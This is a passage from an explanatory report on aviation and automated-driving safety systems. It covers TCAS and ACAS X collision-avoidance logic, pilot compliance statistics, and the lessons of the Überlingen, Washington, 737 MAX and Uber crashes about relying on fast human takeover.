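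The radio messages caused more trouble than the flying. Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Another pilot in the area told AIN that he had heard one of the crew report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask. But the tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* includes the operator's statement that the automated messages led to early reports that the pilots were unable to fly. Clearing the airport was the right response whether or not the pilots were incapacitated, but a rescue crew would have needed to know they were awake to decide whether to send doctors or mechanics.

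## Collision avoidance between airliners

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, advises them to climb, descend or level off. Unlike Auto GCAS and Emergency Autoland, which fly the aircraft themselves, TCAS normally depends on the pilot to carry out the fallback action within seconds.

TCAS is the last of several layers of protection. Eastbound and westbound aircraft fly at different altitudes, controllers keep aircraft apart, and TCAS matters mostly in the final minute after those layers have failed (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). The United States required it on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold while the rate of midair collisions fell almost a hundredfold,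 to about one per 650 million flight hours. Better radar, procedures and training account for part of that fall. In simulations that isolate its effect, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by an estimated factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

The current version, TCAS II, finds other aircraft by querying their transponders, which are radios that reply automatically. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS then calculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest if both keep their present speed and direction. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, would be closest in 40 seconds.

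If both the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, the crew gets a traffic advisory, which helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, which specifies a vertical manoeuvre. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that pilots learn to obey a resolution advisory immediately but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The manoeuvres are vertical because airliners climb and descend more readily than they turn, and because doing so keeps them on their route.

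TCAS chooses a resolution advisory in two steps. It first simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance when the aircraft are closest. It then simulates several advisories in that direction, which for a descent range from "do not climb" to a fast descent, and picks the mildest that leaves enough vertical distance. Each simulation assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react.

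Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from collision, and need 400 feet of vertical separation. Telling one of them "Do not climb" would add no separation, because neither is climbing. A descent at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) gives about 460 feet if the pilot reacts after five seconds and then pushes the nose down at the standard quarter of a g. TCAS would choose that descent. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, the same manoeuvre gives only about 335 feet.

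When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that they don't pick the same direction. Every transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. If it chooses to descend, it sends the message "do not descend", and the other system then considers only upward advisories. Katz and colleagues point out that the two aircraft could find a better joint solution by sharing all their measurements, but this would need more communication and computing.

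### The Überlingen collision

Coordination between the two systems works only if each crew follows its own system's advice. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller who had noticed the conflict late told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the 757 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

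Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Neither the controller nor TCAS had information about the other's instructions. Katz and colleagues also list the design of TCAS as a factor, because its logic can work badly when pilots behave very differently from what it assumes.

Under the current rule, a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The crew tells the controller that they are responding to an advisory, and the controller then stops giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also specifies that once TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the crew returns to the last altitude the controller assigned. Giving the advisory priority makes sense because TCAS updates it every second and has already coordinated its direction with the other aircraft,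 while a controller relies on radar that updates more slowly and may be busy with a dozen other flights.

### How often pilots follow an advisory

EUROCONTROL, the organization that coordinates air traffic across Europe, used radar recordings to measure how often pilots obey this rule. An aircraft's transponder can report TCAS resolution advisories to radar stations on the ground. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, collected these reports from the busiest part of European airspace over 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. They found one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

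For each first advisory that lasted at least eight seconds, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS had called for. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of advisories, responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 4%, and flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. The opposite responses were the most alarming, because they can turn a near miss into a collision.

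Most of these opposite responses were caused by the method. About two-thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off, typically because an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards an altitude just below or above another aircraft. Suppose a jet is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when it gets such an advisory. If the pilot reacts in five seconds and then pushes the nose down at a quarter of a g, the climb rate falls by about 1,450 feet per minute over the next three seconds. Eight seconds after the advisory, the jet is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The original method classed this as an opposite response, although the pilot did what the standard assumes. A similar problem affects aircraft in level flight that get a "descend" advisory, since even a perfect response takes 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute.

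A revision in 2021 therefore added a second method, which allows for the initial vertical speed, a five-second reaction and a limit on acceleration. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, give the results of both methods on a corrected set of 1,176 advisories, leaving out those whose required vertical speed the radar messages did not contain:

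| Response after eight seconds | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not separate | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The revised method gives 59% for airline flights alone and 40% for business jets. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use this method to monitor their own crews.

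The revision mainly raises the compliance figure for level-off advisories, to more than 60%. Under the revised figures, pilots followed only 30% of advisories to climb and 34% of advisories to descend, and in about a quarter of cases the radar showed no response. More time did not improve compliance, as pilots were following 21% of the climb advisories that were still active after 12 seconds. The revised data therefore still show low compliance, but they no longer support the finding that a third of pilots fly the wrong way.

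It is harder to say how much danger crews create by not following advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski examined the closest encounters, in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Crews who followed a "descend" advisory passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. These averages come from only five and nine cases, respectively. In one encounter where the crew did not respond to a "climb" advisory, the vertical distance was 24 feet.

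The radar study did not examine why pilots fail to comply. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarizes a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15% of advisories were not followed. The most common reason, at 45%, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. US crews may decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it, or if they believe that following it would endanger the flight. But visual contact can't be the whole explanation, because it should be rarer at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster, and Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance there too.

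Some crews get no advisory to follow. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4%, and another 0.6% flew in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Rules allow aircraft to fly with a broken TCAS for a limited number of days, and some crews had probably selected the wrong mode. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 2006 collision over Brazil between a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet whose pilots had not realized that their transponder and TCAS were off. Neither crew received an advisory, because each system needs the other aircraft's transponder. Everyone on the Boeing died. The FAA has since made clear that a missing advisory counts as a hazardous failure and that a loss of TCAS must be obvious to the crew.

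### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the resolution advisory, and the pilot can take over by disconnecting it. If the autopilot is off, the cockpit display shows the pilot how far to raise or lower the nose. Airbus says the function is meant to help crews follow advisories as well as possible, and cites the EUROCONTROL findings as a reason for it.

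A rough calculation shows how much a reliable response could be worth. Suppose two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, each crew independently has a 55% chance of following its advisory, and a crew that does not follow might as well have no TCAS. Both crews respond in 30% of such encounters, one does in 50% and neither does in 20%. With the simulated reductions of 62 and 8, the remaining risk is

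0.30/62 + 0.50/8 + 0.20 ≈ 0.27

or a reduction by a factor of less than four. If each crew followed 95% of the time, the factor would be about 35. The first figure is too pessimistic, since a weak response is still better than none, but the benefit of TCAS clearly depends heavily on the second crew.

Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. However, they did not separate aircraft with the Airbus function from those without it, so their data do not show whether the function delivers this benefit in service.

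There are also reasons to let the pilot refuse an advisory. According to FAA guidance quoted by Maggard, TCAS supplements the pilot, who keeps the primary responsibility for avoiding collisions. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so it could advise a descent towards one that the pilot can see. Many level-off advisories concern aircraft that the controller had already separated correctly. In those cases, a slow or gentle response does little harm, but an excessive one may create a conflict with a third aircraft.

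The pilot's role also affects how reliable the equipment has to be. The FAA classes an incorrect resolution advisory as hazardous, which calls for software at assurance level B. But it accepts a higher failure rate than usual for that severity, because pilots can look out of the window and controllers are watching too. This allowance would be harder to justify if the autopilot flew every advisory and nobody could stop it.

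### ACAS X: replacing rules with costs

The rules of TCAS II are also hard to change. Engineers wrote them by hand as many "if–then" statements, and changing one can affect the number of alerts and collisions in ways that are hard to predict. As traffic grew denser, TCAS II produced more nuisance alerts, especially near airports. Around 2010, the FAA began to support a successor, ACAS X. It is a family of systems: Xa is for airliners, Xu for larger drones, sXu for smaller drones, and Xr for helicopters.

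ACAS X uses a table that gives a cost for every advisory in every situation, and it issues the advisory with the lowest cost. Engineers compute the table in advance by treating an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices whose results are partly random. Katz and colleagues describe its four parts:

- A state describes the situation at one moment. For Xa it consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.
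- The actions are the available advisories, including none.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state. It allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late.
- The costs are very high for a collision and much lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer finds the choices with the lowest penalty by dynamic programming, which starts at the end and works backwards. It first assigns penalties to the final moment, when the aircraft either collide or do not. One step earlier, it calculates the average penalty of each action from the states that might follow, and keeps the action with the lowest. It repeats this until it has covered the whole encounter.

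A toy example with invented numbers shows how the penalty assigned to an alert changes its timing. Thirty seconds before a possible collision, there is a 10% chance that the other aircraft will keep coming and a 90% chance that it will level off. Ten seconds later, the system will have detected which. An alert now always prevents the collision, but an alert after ten seconds fails 5% of the time. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and c for an alert.

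Working backwards, the computer starts at 20 seconds. If the other aircraft has levelled off, the cheapest action is to do nothing, which costs 0. If it is still coming, doing nothing costs 1,000 and an alert costs c + 0.05 × 1,000 = c + 50. At 30 seconds the choice is therefore between

alert now: c

wait: 0.1 × (c + 50) + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1c + 5

If each alert carries a penalty of 2, waiting has an expected penalty of 5.2, so the system alerts at 30 seconds, and nine out of ten alerts are unnecessary. If each alert carries a penalty of 20, waiting has an expected penalty of 7, so the system waits until 20 seconds. This eliminates the unnecessary alerts, but one encounter in 200 ends in a collision. The system switches from alerting at 30 seconds to waiting when the penalty for an alert reaches about 5.6.

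Real tables show the same kind of behaviour. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but would not meet for some time, it can be best to wait, because it is not yet clear which will end up higher. They also recommend no advisory just before some collisions that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent, because an alert would add a penalty without any benefit.

Altitude and position measurements contain errors, so in flight ACAS X works with a set of possible states and their probabilities. If there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 40% chance that it is slightly below, ACAS X averages the costs in the table with those weights and picks the advisory with the lowest average cost. TCAS II uses only a single best estimate of the state.

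The method still depends on human judgement, since somebody has to decide how many nuisance alerts are worth one avoided collision. Katz and colleagues report that engineers spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X, alternating between simulations and changes to the logic. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations had an interest in the result. ACAS X is easier to adjust than TCAS II because engineers can change a penalty and recompute the whole table, without guessing how a new rule will interact with the others.

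### The evidence for ACAS X

Real collisions are too rare to show how well such a system works, so most of the evidence comes from simulated encounters. Researchers fitted a statistical model to the close encounters between aircraft in nine months of radar recordings from across much of the United States. The model can generate any number of similar encounters. Engineers then simulate each one with and without the system and count near midair collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

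Even near misses can be rare. If the probability of a near miss in an encounter is one in a billion, engineers need to simulate billions of encounters to estimate it reliably. They can reduce this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then giving each one less weight in the result.

A system can perform well on average and still have particular weaknesses, so engineers also search for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the simulated surroundings and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. This can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it cannot prove that the system has none.

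Formal verification adds proofs to these searches. Researchers have applied it to several mathematical descriptions of the problem and to neural networks that compress the large ACAS X table into a smaller program. For example, a verification tool can check that the network always recommends an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Even with such a proof, avoiding a collision still depends on the pilot following the advisory.

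Flight tests check whether the simulations match reality. The developers of Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems and showed how pilots reacted to the alerts. They then flew the system in ordinary operations around the United States for nine months, and as a result changed the traffic advisories and the software that tracks other aircraft. Katz and colleagues say the scripted flights are not meant to prove that the system meets its safety targets.

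The least certain assumption may be how pilots respond. The ACAS X model allows for late responses, but in Europe a quarter of crews given a "climb" advisory had shown no response after eight seconds. A simulation in which nearly every pilot eventually responds will therefore overstate the system's benefit.

US documents suggest that airlines have not adopted ACAS Xa. The FAA standard for Xa took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment. However, Maggard reported in September 2023 that the FAA had certified no Xa unit and had received no application. In January 2026, US accident investigators still called Xa the next step after TCAS II. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists Xa with TCAS II among the systems "currently mandated" in Europe, but this seems to mean that either one satisfies the legal requirement, not that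 airlines already use Xa.

### The Washington collision of 2025

The investigators, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), had been studying a collision that TCAS II did not prevent. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the world's first midair collision involving a jet airliner in nine years.

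*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes several warnings that failed to keep a helicopter and a jet apart. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he could see it and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. It was dark, and the jet was one of five aircraft approaching from the south. About 20 seconds before the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the control tower. The controller again asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he could see the jet.

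The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together, with up to 12 aircraft on the frequency. The NTSB concluded that combining the two jobs had reduced his awareness of the situation, although enough staff were available to split the jobs. He also had reason to expect the helicopter to keep clear, because its crew had said they would and this arrangement usually worked.

The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and no resolution advisory followed. TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level. According to Wagner, the system worked as designed, and its designers chose that limit to reduce nuisance alerts. NASA's software for light aircraft has a similar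 gap around runways, for a similar reason.

The NTSB used simulations to find out what newer equipment would have changed. With ACAS Xa, the jet's crew would have received the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but still no resolution advisory, because ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits as TCAS II. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%. A developmental version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter reduced the risk by more than 50%, even with the jet's TCAS II unchanged.

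NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that the recommendations include moving new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, adding symbols to traffic displays to show which way other aircraft are heading, and redesigning helicopter routes to keep them vertically separate from the paths of arriving and departing aircraft. The recommendations also support wider use of ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the satellite-based positions that others broadcast. The jet in the collision was broadcasting its position but could not receive those of other aircraft. The ROTOR Act, which would extend this equipment to more aircraft, passed the US Senate unanimously in December 2025.

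Lowering the height limit would address the gap in TCAS most directly, but Wagner reports only the benefit, not how many extra advisories crews would receive on ordinary approaches. Aircraft on these approaches often fly close together on purpose, and a pilot who responds to an advisory has to abandon the landing.

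## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Uber test car: protection that relied on a quick human response

TCAS relies on pilots to respond within seconds, and many respond late or too weakly. Two other designs relied on people to act just as fast when the automation itself went wrong. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had to recognize and stop an unwanted automatic movement of the tail. An employee in the driver's seat of Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, had to handle emergencies. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the Uber car killed a pedestrian in March 2018.

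### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and farther forward. The FAA (2022) explains that this makes the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

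The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS, which had the parts of a safety protocol. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. Its trigger was an angle of attack above a threshold that depended on speed, and its action was to move the stabilizer to push the nose down. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS commanded nose-down movement again five seconds after they released the switches.

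The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. If that sensor stuck at a high value, the condition that triggered MCAS persisted, and each press of the trim switches only reset MCAS for another command. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position, so the movements could add up. Suppose each command moves it 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees each time. After five commands, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position, as far as one uncorrected command would have moved it.

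These movements had grown larger during development. Boeing first designed MCAS for higher speeds, then extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther for the same effect. According to *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a news account of the Indonesian accident report, Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, well beyond the figure in its original safety assessment.

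### A hazard rating that depended on the pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the rating for failures that reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. A "catastrophic" rating would have set a failure target 10,000 times stricter and ruled out a design that a single faulty sensor could defeat.

The lower rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. They would notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and immediately trim the aircraft back or hold it level with the column alone. If the movement continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorized procedure that includes switching off the electric trim. The NTSB notes that FAA guidance permitted these assumptions and that Boeing used them for all its models.

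AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed pilot response time as three seconds. The stabilizer took about ten seconds to move the full 2.5 degrees, so it would move less than 0.8 degrees before a pilot responded in three. The Indonesian investigators found that the crew in the first crash took about eight seconds, as did another crew who met the same fault the evening before. By then the stabilizer would have moved about 2 degrees.

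Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. It did not simulate a failed sensor, which sets off several other alarms at the same time. The NTSB writes that pilots assessed MCAS running to its maximum authority, but according to the Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, no test let the stabilizer reach the 2.5-degree limit. The same findings contradict the assumption that pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone, because repeated activations could leave it too far out of trim.

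The analysis was also circular. Boeing assumed pilots would respond quickly, which made the hazard look less severe. The milder rating justified a design with less redundancy, and that design depended more heavily on a quick response.

### The two accident flights

On the evening of 28 October 2018, the first crew to face the fault took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, in a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. A stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After countering several MCAS commands, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He reconnected it, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely in Jakarta.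 The captain later told an engineer about the conflicting instrument readings, but not about the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive until they retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS gave more than 20 commands. The crew countered each one with the trim switches, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

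These pilots could override every command and did so for several minutes, but they did not use the cutout switches, the only lasting override. They may not have recognized a runaway stabilizer because the movement stopped whenever they trimmed. The NTSB concludes that Boeing's assessment did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect the pilots' response.

After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA ordered a revised procedure that stressed the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had information the Lion Air crews had lacked. On 10 March 2019, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The NTSB believes a bird had probably knocked off the left sensor's vane.

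MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected this. He fully countered the second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, which could have relieved the load on the control column, so they had to keep pulling to stay level. The flight recorder shows two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim about half a minute before impact, so the crew had probably switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

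SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that opposing MCAS became harder and eventually impossible. Investigators still disagree about the crew's role. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The article also notes that regulators had required written instructions but no formal training. France's investigators, the BEA (2023), accept the findings about MCAS and object mainly to how the report treats the crew's performance.

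Both sides can be right. A crew that takes every step in the right order may well save the aircraft, but only one of the three crews that faced the fault saved theirs. The two failures are enough to reject a safety analysis that assumes the crew will succeed, although three cases are far too few to estimate a success rate.

### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's changes for more than 22 months. The FAA lists three main changes to MCAS:

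- It compares both sensors and ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees.
- It acts once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value, and the pilot's trim switches no longer reset it.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

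When the two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which is right, so MCAS turns off. The aircraft then lacks the extra column force in the rare conditions for which Boeing added it, but this is much less dangerous than a false activation. Auto GCAS switches itself off for the same reason when it cannot verify its attitude data. The comparison would not catch two sensors that fail in the same way, but the other two limits help in that case.

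Boeing's *737 Updates* states that pilots will "continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". They had that ability on both accident flights. More importantly, the FAA required that safe flight in the redesigned aircraft after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. When the review found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that still needed a timely crew response, Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the resulting false command. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA added training on MCAS.

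In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alarm a failure could set off before assuming that pilots will respond quickly and correctly. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions. In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times. The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without a modern system for ranking and displaying alerts. In December 2022, Congress exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX from this deadline, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

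Manufacturers now report that certification takes longer. According to Aviation International News (2026), the head of the French company Dassault said stricter rules introduced after the 737 MAX crashes had delayed its Falcon 10X business jet by two years. A manufacturer that misses a date has reasons to blame regulators, and a longer certification process does not by itself show that assumptions about pilots have become more realistic.

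### The Uber car that waited one second

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system. On the night of 18 March 2018 it was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when a woman crossed the road ahead, away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did:

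| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still, then moving along the next lane |
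| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors therefore detected her in time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no measured movement. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses more than five metres of road in four seconds, which a continuous track would easily show. The system also had no rule that people might cross a road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that possibility.

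At 1.2 seconds the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need for braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then started "action suppression", one second in which it did not brake. During that second the system could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

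After one second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The car was doing 43 mph and had about 22 metres left when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but the limit on how fast braking could build up would have kept it at about 35 mph even without the one-second delay. Removing the delay would therefore have helped little unless the system could also brake more sharply.

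The NTSB accepts that a brief delay can be technically reasonable in a system that still produces many false alarms. Auto GCAS also waits to avoid nuisance activations, but only while a pilot could still recover the aircraft. Uber's system delayed its response when almost no time remained for anyone to act, and it relied on a person who had received no warning.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization,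 the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention.

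The operator had looked towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If hazards appear at random moments, such an operator will be looking away when a third of them appear, so relying on her reduces the risk by a factor of three at best. Uber had put two people in each car until about five months before the crash, when it moved to one so that it could run more cars.

Uber later ended the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this does not show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to predict that people might cross outside a crosswalk. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the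 new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### How quickly people take over

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to regain control from an automated car after a warning or a visible hazard. The mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. At the Uber car's speed, a car travels about 54 metres in 2.72 seconds, and about 83 metres in a time one standard deviation longer.

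The standard deviation describes how much the average times differed between experimental conditions, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so it does not give the share of drivers who would miss a particular deadline. For a safety case, the slowest drivers matter more than the average, and Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. People took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time if the situation was urgent.

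Drivers on real roads may take even longer than these figures suggest. Most of the experiments use simulators, and the participants know they are being observed. The experiments also usually measure takeover time only up to the first movement of the wheel or pedals, whether or not it is the right one. The Uber operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The 737 MAX pilots had a harder task than braking, since they had to work out which of several alarms mattered and then follow a procedure, so driving studies are of little use for estimating how long that should take.

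The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why such arrangements tend to fail. In *Ironies of Automation*, she argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever could not be automated, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People lose the skill to take over if they rarely practise it. They also need to know what has been happening, and a driver who looks up from a phone has about a second to work that out. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant.

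Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The Uber car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and its operator had completed the same route 73 times before. Her case is an imperfect example of this limit, since she chose to watch a show and recordings captured her looking down well before half an hour had passed. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it checked its recordings only occasionally.

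The NTSB reviewed later research from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so better automation can make its human supervisor less effective. If a system fails a tenth as often but its supervisor becomes three times as likely to miss each failure, accidents fall to about 30% of the original number, rather than the 10% that the lower failure rate alone would suggest.

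### What training, alerts and driver monitoring can do

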